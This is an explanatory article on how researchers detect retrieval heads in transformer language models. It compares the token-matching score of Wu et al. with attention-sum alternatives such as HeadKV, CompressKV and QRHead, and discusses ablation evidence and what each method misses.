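# Attention-based detection of retrieval heads, and the heads it cannot see

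## How an attention head reads and writes, and how retrieval is tested

Retrieval heads are the attention heads in a language model that carry information from the input to the answer. An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and a large model has a thousand or more of them. The name comes from *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), in which Wu, Wang and colleagues examined four families of models and found that roughly one head in twenty was a retrieval head. When they disabled those heads, the models still wrote fluently but could no longer find a fact in a long document and made one up instead.

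Engineers can use a list of retrieval heads to reduce the memory that a long document takes up, by keeping full records for those heads and fewer for the other heads. Researchers can use it to check whether the retrieval heads were active when a model invented an answer.

Researchers usually find retrieval heads by tracking attention while the model answers a question. A head's score increases when the token it attends to most is in the relevant passage and is also the token the model is generating. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, object that this measures where a head reads but not what it writes. "Reading" and "writing" are the field's shorthand for two separate calculations, and the objection is hard to judge without knowing both.

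### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. How a word is split can depend on what comes before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the example of the name Ralph, which may be a single token after a space but split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. So the same name can be one token in a passage and two in an answer.

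The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector is a list of numbers, from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, so the final state at a position is the sum of the original token vector and every component's contribution. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and later layers read what earlier layers wrote to it.

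Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and attention heads both add to the vector at each position. MLPs transform the vector at one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. A fact 20,000 tokens back can therefore reach the current position only through an attention head or a chain of them.

### One head, two jobs

Suppose the model has reached position t and is about to produce the next token. A head multiplies the current state by a query matrix, W_Q, which gives a query vector q. It also multiplies the state at every position j up to t by a key matrix, W_K, which gives a key vector k_j for each. The better q and k_j match, the higher position j scores. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

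α_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, and α_j is the attention weight on position j. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √d, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights determine how much each position counts, but not what information will move.

The second job belongs to two other matrices. A value matrix, W_V, extracts a value vector v_j from the state at position j, and an output matrix, W_O, maps that vector back to the size of the residual stream. The head's output from position j is

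o_j = α_j · W_O · v_j

and the head adds the sum of these vectors, over all positions, to the stream at position t.

Elhage and colleagues call the query and key matrices the QK circuit and the value and output matrices the OV circuit. They treat the two as separable because, in the formula, the attention weight is a single number. It can scale the vector W_O·v_j but cannot change its direction, which carries the content. They imagine running the model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with the attention weights frozen at those values. In the second run, the recorded values replace the QK circuits' output, and everything the heads contribute comes through their OV circuits.

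In many recent models, including the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models that Gema and colleagues study, several heads share the same keys and values, but each has its own query and W_O. These heads can therefore still write different things from the same position.

Attention weights don't fully show what information a head moves. By the middle of the network, earlier heads have added information about the surrounding text to the state at position j, so a head that attends to the last word of a sentence may pick up a name from the beginning of it. Sometimes a head also attends to a position without moving much information from it. When nothing matches, many heads attend mostly to a default position such as the first token of the input, where the value vector tends to be small.

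### From the final state to a word

After the last layer, the model rescales the final state at position t to a standard size, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns it into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit for token y is the dot product of the rescaled state with u_y, the row of W_U for that token. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Wu et al. and Gema et al. both use greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the token with the highest logit.

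Because the final state is a sum, we can estimate how much a single head added directly to a single token's logit. Researchers call this the head's logit contribution. The estimate is approximate because the rescaling acts on the whole sum at once. It also leaves out indirect effects, since a head may write something that affects the logits only after a later head or MLP has processed it.

### Induction heads

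The idea of a retrieval head grew out of the earlier discovery of induction heads, which follow the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

Elhage and colleagues found these heads in tiny models with two attention layers and worked out how they operate. A head in the first layer copies some information about each token into the next position. The induction head in the second layer builds its keys from those copies and matches the current token against them. It therefore attends to B, the token after the earlier A, and its OV circuit raises B's logit.

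Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a definition with two conditions, to be checked on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier match, which they call prefix matching. Its output must also raise that token's logit, which they call copying. So the definition has one condition on attention and another on output. (They went on to argue that such heads drive much of what models learn from their context. For small models they had causal evidence from knocking heads out; for large ones the evidence was mostly correlational.)

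Wu and colleagues conceived of retrieval heads as copying heads. Because some heads continue a repeated pattern by copying, they reasoned that others might copy conditionally, selecting from a long text the words that a question calls for. They were also inspired by CopyNet, an older network that copied words from its input into its output.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second type of induction head, which copies whole words as units of meaning instead of individual tokens and matters for tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. In some tasks, the answer cannot be copied because it is not in the input. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", where the right continuation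 is Cairo.

### The needle in the haystack

Finding retrieval heads requires a task that depends on retrieval and little else. The standard choice is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt released as *Needle In A Haystack* (2023). The tester inserts a short statement (the needle) into a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks the model about the needle. The tester repeats this with the needle at different depths and with haystacks of different lengths.

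Haize Labs' *The Thorn in a HaizeStack Test for Long-Context Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes Kamradt's haystack as a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham. According to the needle, the best thing to do in San Francisco is to sit in Dolores Park with a sandwich on a sunny day. By design, nothing in the essays would lead a model to say that. Wu and colleagues likewise chose needles unrelated to the haystack and checked by hand that the model could not answer from what it had learned in training, so that a correct answer had to come from the text.

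In the original test, the question and the needle share wording, as the database company Chroma points out in its study of long inputs. The question asks for the best thing to do in San Francisco, and the needle contains nearly the same phrase. This makes the test easier, because a model can find the needle by matching words and then copy what comes next, which is close to what an induction head does. Literal retrieval means answering by copying words from the needle. In non-literal retrieval, the wording of the question or the answer does not match the needle, so the model has to use the needle's meaning.

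### NoLiMa

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi et al., 2025) presents the NoLiMa benchmark, designed to minimise literal matches of this kind. In one example, the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The needle and the question share no place name, so the model must link them using its own knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden. This is a one-hop question. A two-hop version asks about Saxony, the state that contains Dresden.

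Modarressi and colleagues measured far less overlap between question and needle in NoLiMa than in the original needle test. The answer still appears word for word in the needle, because every needle contains a character's name and that name is the correct answer. In the example, the model has to produce "Yuki", which it can copy from the needle.

The needle set has 58 combinations of needle and question. *HeadMem* (2026), a study of memory in long-context models, places each one at five depths in shuffled text from books, for 290 trials at each context length. Models do much worse on this test than on conventional question answering. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.7% of NoLiMa questions correctly with 4,000 tokens of context and 17.2% with 32,000. Its accuracy on a conventional question-answering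 task in the same study fell from 86.4% to 77.0%.

NoLiMa counts an answer as correct if it contains the right name. Gema and colleagues score the same questions with ROUGE-L, a measure from research on automatic summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, with gaps allowed, in both the model's answer and the reference answer. Their score is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the reference. If the reference is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" and the model writes "you should eat lunch in Dolores Park", the shared sequence is "eat in Dolores Park", four words of six, and the score is 0.67. With a one-word reference such as "Yuki", an answer scores 1 if the name appears and 0 otherwise.

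### Switching heads off

A high detector score shows only that a head behaved in a certain way while the model answered. To learn whether the model needed the head, researchers disable it and test the model again. This is called ablation, and there are several kinds.

The crudest intervention is masking, or zero-ablation, which removes the head's output so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. Wu and colleagues mask the highest-scoring heads and, as a control, mask the same number of random heads, because any network will fail at something if enough of it is removed. The way a model fails can also be informative. With some retrieval heads masked, a model's answer included the sandwich but left out Dolores Park. With all of them masked, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

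Masking a head may cause later layers to malfunction simply because they were never trained with a head missing. Mean-ablation is less disruptive because it usually replaces the head's output with its average over many inputs. This removes the information specific to the current text but keeps the residual stream in the range the later layers were trained on.

Gema and colleagues use the term slightly differently. They replace the head's query vector with an average query, computed over 50 trials, and leave the values and W_O unchanged. They describe the resulting attention weights as approximately uniform, so the head adds a roughly even mixture of everything in the context. In describing their software, they instead mention setting the queries to zero, which would make the weights exactly uniform. In both versions the head can still write, but what it reads no longer depends on the current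 query.

Activation patching tests whether restoring a single head's activation helps the model recover the correct answer. The researcher runs the model once on the normal prompt (the clean run) and once with the needle removed or scrambled (the corrupt run), then repeats the corrupt run with one head's activation copied from the clean run. If the correct answer's logit rises relative to that of its strongest competitor, the head carries information the model uses to produce the answer. The rest of the network runs as usual after the copy, so patching also captures effects that pass through later heads and MLPs, which a direct logit contribution misses.

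When several heads do the same work in parallel, ablating them one at a time can make each look dispensable, whereas ablating them together would not. Single-head ablation is also slow, because every head requires another run of the model on every prompt. Gema and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as their own detector, and they ran it on two of their six models.

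## The token-matching score that defined retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues released their detector in April 2024 and published a revised account of the same detector in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They run the needle test and record, at every step of the answer, which token the model produces and which position each head attends to most.

### Two conditions and a fraction

Call the question q, the needle k and the haystack x, and suppose the model is about to produce token w. Every head has an attention weight on each earlier position, and one position, j, has the largest. By Wu et al.'s definition, the head copies w if

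1. w is one of the needle's tokens, and
2. position j lies inside the needle and the token at j is w.

(Any head that meets condition 2 also meets condition 1, so in practice there is one thing to check.) Let g_h be the set of needle tokens that head h copies in the course of the answer. Its retrieval score for that test is

score(h) = |g_h| / |k|

which is the number of tokens the head copied divided by the number of tokens in the needle.

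In this example, the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on any sunny day", which has ten tokens if each word counts as one. The model repeats the needle perfectly, and the table follows one imaginary head through the answer.

| Token generated | Where the head's largest weight falls | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | yes |
| a | first token of the input | no |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | yes |
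| in | "sandwich" in the needle | no |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | yes |
| Park | "Park" in the needle | yes |
| on | first token of the input | no |
| any | first token of the input | no |
| sunny | "sunny" in the needle | yes |
| day | "day" in one of the essays | no |

The head copied five of the ten tokens, so it scores 0.5. The token "in" didn't count because the head attended to the wrong word in the needle, and "day" didn't count because the head attended to the right word in the wrong place.

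Wu and colleagues wrote three sets of questions, needles and haystacks. They tested each set at 20 haystack lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle placed at 10 depths for each length. That makes 600 tests per model, and a head's final score is its average over them. If a head scored 0.5 in 150 tests and 0 in the other 450, its final score would be 0.125.

Wu and colleagues count a head as a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1, so this one would qualify. They explain the threshold both as copying in at least 10% of the tests and as retrieving at least 10% of the tokens asked for. But a head that copies the whole needle in a tenth of the tests has the same average as one that copies a tenth of the needle every time. To tell such heads apart, they also report an activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token.

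The 0.1 cut-off is a convention. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) also used 600 samples and three needles, on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, but set the cut-off at 0.5. Fewer than 1% of heads in the models Wu and colleagues studied would have met that cut-off.

Wu and colleagues report that the ranking of the top heads stops changing after a modest number of tests, and that going from 10 needles to 100 made no difference on Mistral 7B. This is good evidence that 600 tests are enough, but not that a different kind of question would pick out the same heads, because in every test the model had to repeat the needle verbatim.

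### What the score found in 2024

Wu and colleagues ran the detector on models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, most with 6 to 34 billion parameters. These models date from 2023 or early 2024, and several generations have followed, so the numbers may not hold for current models.

In every model, most heads did little or no copying. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero, and another 25% to 52% scored above zero but below 0.1. Only 3% to 6% passed the 0.1 threshold, and between 0.1% and 0.8% scored above 0.5. Scores drop quickly even among the top heads. Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), a catalogue page that reproduces the notes to Wu et al.'s code, lists the ten best heads of Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on long texts. Head 19 in layer 16 scores 0.94 and head 15 in layer 11 0.92, but the fifth head scores 0.61 and the tenth 0.40.

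Retrieval heads also differed in how often they activated. Llama-2-7B-80K had 12 heads that copied at least one token in every test, and Yi-6B-200K had 36. Other heads were more selective. On the San Francisco needle, some copied the whole sentence, while others became active only for a phrase such as "in Dolores Park".

The same heads scored highly in models derived from the same base model. Wu and colleagues correlated the scores of all heads in pairs of models and got 0.84 for Llama-2-7B and its long-text version, 0.87 for Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 for Mistral-7B and Mixtral, a larger model apparently built from it. They conclude that retrieval heads form during the original training and that later training reuses them. This is one of their more solid results, since the later training differed so much between cases. Correlations between model families were below 0.1, but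 we can conclude little from this because a given head in a Llama model, such as head 19 in layer 16, has no counterpart in a Qwen model.

### Masking the heads

All of this is correlational, so Wu and colleagues also masked the top heads and ran needle tests separate from those they had used for detection. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 with its top 20 heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, pushed the score below 50 in all three models they plotted. They saw the same contrast between top and random heads in Jamba, a hybrid that has attention in only some of its layers.

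The errors changed as Wu and colleagues masked more heads. Once they had masked the heads with scores above 0.4, the model began to give partial answers, perhaps because the weaker heads could each supply only a fragment. When the model went on to invent answers, the heads that should have attended to the needle were attending mainly to their default position, the first tokens of the input.

Wu and colleagues then tested more realistic tasks on a single model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. For extractive question answering, where the answer is a piece of the document, they had GPT-4 write questions and answers about individual paragraphs of recent news articles, so that the model could not know the answers from training. They scored the results with F1, a measure of word overlap that penalises both missing and surplus words. F1 was 47.5 with the top 50 heads masked and 32.3 with the top 100 masked,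 compared with 56.7 and 55.4 when the same numbers of random heads were masked. They report these gaps as drops of 9.2 and 23.1 points. Measured from the unmasked model's 55.7, the drops are similar, at 8.2 and 23.4 points.

The baseline matters much more for chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Wu and colleagues tested the model with and without chain-of-thought on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MuSiQue (questions that combine facts from several paragraphs). MuSiQue scores are F1, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

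| Benchmark | Chain of thought | No masking | Top 100 retrieval heads masked | 100 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | yes | 45.1 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | no | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | yes | 43.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| MMLU | no | 57.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| MuSiQue | yes | 11.4 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| MuSiQue | no | 17.2 | 14.6 | 12.5 |

Wu and colleagues trace the GSM8K result to details of the problem that the model no longer uses. In one example, a shopper buys three pairs each of shorts, pants and shoes. With the retrieval heads masked, the model multiplies the price of the shorts incorrectly, takes a pair of pants to cost $22 rather than $22.50, and leaves out the shoes. It gets a total of $125 instead of $243.

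But masking random heads also cut the model's GSM8K score by more than half, so only part of the collapse is specific to retrieval heads. On MMLU with chain of thought, masking retrieval heads and masking random heads gave scores less than five points apart, and the masked model scored at the level of guessing among four options. MuSiQue scores barely changed, and without chain of thought, masking random heads lowered them slightly more than masking retrieval heads did. This is awkward because MuSiQue is the only one of the three benchmarks that requires the model to find information in supplied text.

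Wu and colleagues also argue that answers given without chain of thought come mostly from the model's internal knowledge and therefore don't need retrieval heads. The MMLU figures fit this claim. The GSM8K figures don't test it, because the model gets only 2.5% right to begin with and its score can barely drop.

The basic masking result has held up on later models. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that masking retrieval heads caused a total collapse of needle recall in an OLMo model. In Qwen2.5, masking 58 retrieval heads reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.58, while masking 58 random heads left it at 1.00. Average scores also remain low. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) reports 0.017 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.020 for Qwen3-8B. The masking results show that the heads the score picks out matter for verbatim retrieval in both old and new models, but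 they cannot show whether the score misses other heads that matter.

### What each part of the rule leaves out

Under this rule, only the position with the largest attention weight counts. Suppose the model is about to write "sandwich". A head with 0.40 of its attention on the first token of the input and 0.35 on "sandwich" gets no credit, while a head with 0.02 on "sandwich" and less on every other token gets full credit. The rule can also miss heads that gather information from several words at once. A head with about 0.15 of its attention on each of six needle words has about 90% of its attention in the right place, but it can get credit only if its weight on the matching word is higher than on each of the other five.

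The word a head attends to most must also lie in the needle, so the score misses heads that retrieve from the question or from text the model has already written. Wu and colleagues believe that retrieval heads carry intermediate results from one step of a chain of thought to the next. Their score cannot detect this because those results are not in any needle, so their only evidence for the claim comes from the masking experiments.

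The requirement that the tokens be identical excludes the most. If the needle contains "crimson" and the model answers "red", no head gets credit for "red", not even one that supplied the colour. The same is true of a translated word or a conclusion drawn from the needle. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) object that a strict copying rule may miss heads that the model uses to paraphrase or reason about a passage.

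The score can miss retrieval even when the answer appears in the needle. A name such as "Ralph" may be one token in the needle and two in the answer, so the tokens don't match. A head may also retrieve the name from the last word of the sentence, where an earlier head copied it, and score zero.

The match can also be too loose. The original San Francisco needle contains "a" twice, and a head that attends to the first "a" while the model writes the second still gets credit. The rule does not test what the head adds to the residual stream, whereas Olsson and colleagues did when they defined induction heads.

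Wu and colleagues also count only the steps at which the model generates its answer, but a model can do some of its retrieval earlier, while processing the question. One head might copy the needle's content to a word in the question, and a second head might read it from there when the answer begins. The first head would score zero despite doing the long-distance retrieval, because it acted before the answer began. The second would also score zero, because it attends to the question rather than the needle.

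Scoring heads only while the model generates its answer is convenient because fast attention software does not return the attention weights. According to the notes on Ecosyste.ms, Wu et al.'s code processes the long text with the fast version and switches to ordinary attention for the answer. Zhang and colleagues instead scored heads by their attention from the words of the question, using realistic tasks rather than needle-in-a-haystack tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the token-matching score. They changed the task as well as the timing, so the disagreement cannot be attributed to timing alone.

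Averaging over whole answers and hundreds of tests hides heads that copy rarely. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same two conditions one token at a time. In five models, they compared the heads copying at a given step with the 20 heads that had the highest average scores. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one, ranged from 0.18 to 0.46.

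They also ran each step once to see which heads copied the token, masked those heads, and ran the step again. On Llama-3.1-8B, this hurt performance far more than masking the same number of heads from the top of the list ranked by average score. Masking 20 heads this way cut accuracy on the needle test from 1.0 to 0. The comparison somewhat favors this method, because they chose the heads for each step already knowing which token would come next. But it shows that a good deal of plain copying happens in heads that a fixed list leaves out.

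### How a short answer caps the score

Dividing by the length of the needle causes no problems in Wu et al.'s own tests. They treat the needle and the answer as the same text, and a model that answers well repeats nearly all of it. A perfect head can therefore score close to 1, and the best head in Llama-2-7B-80K almost does.

When the needle is a full sentence and the answer is one name in it, even a head that copies perfectly gets a low score. If the answer uses m of the needle's n tokens, no head can score more than m/n. Gema and colleagues illustrate their method with a 12-token needle and give the length of NoLiMa answers as 2 to 5 tokens. With those lengths, the maximum score is between 2/12 (0.17) and 5/12 (0.42). At the lower maximum, a head would have to copy the answer perfectly in more than 60% of the tests to average above the 0.1 threshold. If the answer were a single token,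 the maximum would be 1/12 (0.083), and no head in the model could count as a retrieval head.

The ceiling affects the scale of the scores more than the ranking of the heads. Every head faces the same ceiling on a given question, so the top 50 heads will be much the same with or without it. It causes real problems when a researcher applies the 0.1 threshold to a new benchmark, or compares scores between benchmarks with answers of different lengths. But the ceiling is too mild to explain by itself why the top head's score in Gema et al.'s experiments fell from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. Lin and colleagues avoid the ceiling by giving a head 1 or 0 for each token, without dividing.

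### The claim about paraphrase

Wu and colleagues answer the charge that their score finds only copying heads. Their April 2024 version described retrieval heads purely in terms of copying and pasting, but the abstract of the ICLR version says that the heads retrieve information by "either copy-paste or paraphrase". Where they define the score, they add that they detect the heads by copying but observe the same heads active in paraphrasing, question answering and chain-of-thought reasoning.

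If that is right, the narrowness of the rule matters less, because a narrow test can still find the right heads, just as a spelling test might pick out the best readers in a class.

For question answering and chain of thought, the evidence is the masking results above. Both tasks involve a lot of literal copying. The answers to the news questions are pieces of the text, and an arithmetic problem requires the model to carry over the exact numbers. A head that could only copy would be useful in both tasks.

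The evidence on paraphrase comes from an appendix with four worked examples, two of paraphrasing and two of question answering. Each compares the model's output with 100 retrieval heads masked to its output with 100 random heads masked. In one paraphrasing example, the model must reword a sentence about the Whispering Forest of Lunthera, an invented place with murmuring trees and a legend about lost travellers. With random heads masked, it produces a reasonable paraphrase. With retrieval heads masked, it writes about the "Lunthara Woods" and "murmurous shapes" that tell colossal tales. The other paraphrasing example, about an invented lake, shows the same pattern.

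Wu and colleagues give no scores for this and don't count how often it happens. They also don't report where the heads attend during a paraphrase, which would have been the direct way to show that the heads are active. The good paraphrases also keep much of the original wording. The one about the lake, produced with random heads masked, repeats the name "Virelia's Crescent Lake" and ends with the same nine words as the input. Repeating those words would require copying heads even if different heads handled the rewording.

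One hundred heads is also about a tenth of all the heads in the model, if the examples come from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which Wu et al. used for their other downstream tests. Only 3% to 6% of heads pass the threshold in any model, so some of the masked heads would not be retrieval heads by Wu et al.'s own definition.

More importantly, the examples address only half of the objection. They suggest that heads found by copying also contribute to paraphrase, but they don't show that the copying test finds all the heads that contribute, which Zhang et al. and Gema et al. doubt.

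One of the question-answering examples even hints at the opposite. The input describes cliffs known for their crimson hues at sunset and for the rare flowers on their edges. When asked what the cliffs are famous for, the model with 100 retrieval heads masked mentions brilliant red flowers that people use in healing potions. The model invented the potions, but the flowers are in the text, and "red" is a fair rewording of "crimson". This could be a lucky guess, or the information could have reached the answer through heads that Wu and colleagues had not masked.

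## Scores that add up attention instead of matching tokens

A looser rule might find any useful heads that token matching misses. Between July 2024 and October 2025, five groups of researchers each proposed one. The rules still use only attention, but none requires a head's most-attended token to equal the token the model generates. Most are attention-sum scores, which add up a head's attention weights on the relevant positions.

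Adding up can reverse the order of the heads. Take the three heads from the discussion of the token-matching rule, at the moment when the model is about to write "sandwich" from a ten-token needle:

| Head's attention | Token-matching rule | Sum over the needle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 on the first token of the input, 0.35 on "sandwich" | no credit | at least 0.35 |
| 0.02 on "sandwich", less on every other token | full credit | under 0.2 |
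| about 0.15 on each of six needle words | credit only if "sandwich" has the largest weight | about 0.90 |

Three of the five groups wanted to save memory. While a model processes a text, it stores every token's key and value vectors so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text, and engineers shrink it by keeping full records for only some heads. The other two groups wanted to use a model's attention as a search engine. These purposes matter for judging the results, because a list of heads can work well for saving memory or searching without including all the heads that produce an answer.

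### Repeated random tokens

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RazorAttention*, look for retrieval heads without a needle or question. They generate 2,500 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times and feed the result to the model. Because the tokens are random, the input contains repetition but almost no meaning.

Suppose C follows B in the sequence and the model has just reached B for the second time. Tang and colleagues record two attention weights for each head. The echo score is the head's attention to the earlier B, and the induction score is its attention to the earlier C, which is about to repeat. They keep the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores.

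Olsson et al. define an induction head by both its attention and its output, but the induction score measures only attention. Tang and colleagues describe retrieval heads as raising the probability of the words they find, but their score doesn't measure whether the heads do this.

To test the selection, they gave the chosen heads a full cache and limited the other heads to the most recent 4,000 tokens. On a question-answering task, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 46.9% when every head had a full cache and 40.8% when every head was limited. Protecting the chosen heads raised the score to 45.5%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Protecting random heads instead gave 40.7%, about the same as protecting none.

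On the needle test, the same model scored 69.5% when Tang and colleagues protected the top 5% of induction heads plus the 1% of echo heads, and 86.6% when they protected 14% plus 1%. The uncompressed model scored 87.1%. Only 3% to 6% of heads pass Wu et al.'s threshold, so ordinary needle retrieval may use more heads than the token-matching list contains. This evidence is only suggestive, because cutting a head's memory is a different intervention from masking the head. The unprotected heads also kept a "compensation token", an average of the dropped keys and values.

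*RazorAttention*, though, is no better than token matching at finding heads for non-literal retrieval, and may be worse. It gives credit for partial attention and can count heads that act before an answer begins, but it identifies a head only by its response to a repeated token. The test input is a string of random tokens, which would give a head that connects Dresden with the Semper Opera House nothing to connect.

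### Attention to the whole answer

In *Not All Heads Matter* (2024), Fu, Cai and colleagues object that the token-matching score rewards only copying and gives nearly 70% of heads a score of zero, which makes it little help for dividing memory among all the heads. Their method, HeadKV, changes both the needle and the score.

The new needle has three parts: a reasoning step, a wrong answer and a correct answer. In their example, the model has to work out from the ages of John and Mary which of them is younger, and then give that person's favourite thing. At each step of the answer, the score takes the head's N largest attention weights, where N is the length of the answer, and adds up those that fall on the correct answer:

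score(h) = (1/N) · Σ_t Σ_i a_t,i (counting only positions in the correct answer)

Here a_t,i is the head's i-th largest attention weight at step t. If the answer has six tokens and a head puts 0.15 of its attention on each of them at each of six steps, those weights add up to 0.90 per step, and the head's score is 6 × 0.90 / 6 = 0.90.

Fu and colleagues call the heads they find "retrieval-reasoning heads", which overstates what the score measures. The score finds heads that attend to the right answer in a task where reaching that answer takes some reasoning. It doesn't count attention to the reasoning step, so a head that attends only to the ages of John and Mary scores zero.

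Helpfully, they tested the two changes separately. They limited the cache to an average of 128 entries per head, shared it out according to each set of scores, and averaged the results over six question-answering datasets:

| How the memory was shared out | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Token-matching score, ordinary needles | 30.38 | 31.01 |
| New score, ordinary needles | 31.04 | 31.02 |
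| New score, reasoning needles | 32.00 | 31.41 |
| Full cache, for comparison | 32.90 | 32.98 |

Dropping the token match gained 0.66 points on Llama and 0.01 on Mistral. Changing the needles gained more, 0.96 and 0.39. These differences are small, and Fu and colleagues reported the best result from up to eight settings of an allocation parameter, so the Mistral figures in particular are weak evidence. Part of the gain on Llama could also come from how memory is allocated. Each head gets extra memory in proportion to its score, and a rule that gives most heads zero can't distinguish a nearly useful head from a useless one. A smoother score would help with that even if its top 50 heads were the same.

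Ten months later, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CompressKV*, proposed a simpler sum. (They are a different group from the Lin and Li whose work on dynamic retrieval heads came up earlier.) If A is the answer span in the needle and y_t is the token the model generates at step t, then

score(h) = Σ_t 1[y_t ∈ A] · Σ_{j∈A} α_t,j

The term 1[y_t ∈ A] equals 1 if the generated token occurs in the answer span and 0 otherwise. So the score adds up the head's attention to the whole span, but only at steps where the model generates one of the span's tokens.

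Lin, Wang and colleagues again use the San Francisco needle as their example. As the model writes "sandwich", one head spreads its attention over "sandwich" and neighbouring words such as "eat" and "a thing", but "sandwich" doesn't get the most attention. Adding up the attention detects this head even though token matching misses it. The researchers call such heads "semantic retrieval heads" because they see attention to the surrounding words as attention to meaning.

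That may be true of some of them, but the rule doesn't test for it. The rule no longer requires the generated token to match the attended token, but it still requires the generated token to match one in the needle. So no head gets credit when the model rewords the answer, such as by writing "red" for "crimson". When the wording does match, a head that attends to the answer span for a quite different reason still gets full credit.

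Masking the top 20 of these heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 sharply reduced its accuracy on the needle test and made it invent more answers. So the heads matter for literal retrieval, which the test measures. The compression results are weaker evidence about the detector. Using the top four heads in each layer to select which tokens to keep gave an average score of 44.96 on a set of long-text tasks, against 43.76 for an existing method that uses all the heads. But using the top 12 heads per layer also gave 44.96, and using the top 24 gave 44.30. If the choice of heads mattered a great deal here, adding so many more should have lowered the score further.

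### Attention from the question

*RazorAttention* finds heads without having the model generate an answer, but its test doesn't involve meaning. Zhang and colleagues' detector, QRHead (for "query-focused retrieval head"), does take meaning into account, and it doesn't need a generated answer either. It gives the model a set of documents followed by a question, and measures attention from the words of the question to the document that holds the answer.

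Let q be the question, |q| its length in tokens, and D* the relevant document or documents. For one example, the score is

score(h) = (1/|q|) · Σ_{i∈q} Σ_{j∈D*} α_i→j

where α_i→j is the head's attention weight from question token i to document token j. In words, this is the average share of its attention that the head gives to the relevant material as the model reads the question. If a four-token question gives the relevant document 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 of a head's attention, the head scores 0.25. Its final score is the average over all the examples.

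These scores require a label for the relevant document but not an answer, so it doesn't matter whether the answer repeats the document's wording, how a name splits into tokens, or how short the answer is compared with the passage.

For detection, Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. Each history has about 115,000 tokens, and each exchange in it counts as a document. The irrelevant exchanges resemble the relevant one far more than Paul Graham's essays resemble a sentence about sandwiches inserted into them, so a head can't do well just by attending to whatever looks out of place.

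#### Masking the two lists

Masking the top 32 QRHeads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of its heads, made the model fail the ordinary needle test almost completely. Its performance declined much less when the top 32 token-matching heads were masked instead.

The comparison used a needle test, which favored the token-matching score because its heads had been selected on needle tests. QRHead's heads had been selected on questions about chat histories. The task was also literal, so the result can't be explained by the fact that the token-matching score was never meant for paraphrase. This suggests that token matching misses important heads even in literal retrieval, and that a detector based only on attention can find them.

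This complicates the case against attention-based detection. When a token-matching list is incomplete, it may be because the match is too strict, not because the score leaves out what heads write.

Still, the two lists overlap more than chance would predict. The top 32s share only 8 heads, but the top 64s share 32. Unrelated lists would share about one head in the top 32 and four in the top 64. Zhang and colleagues take the small overlap in the top 32 to show that the two kinds of head have distinct roles. The larger overlap in the top 64 suggests a weaker conclusion, that many heads are on both lists but in a different order. The order still matters for a test that masks exactly 32 heads, because it determines which heads are masked.

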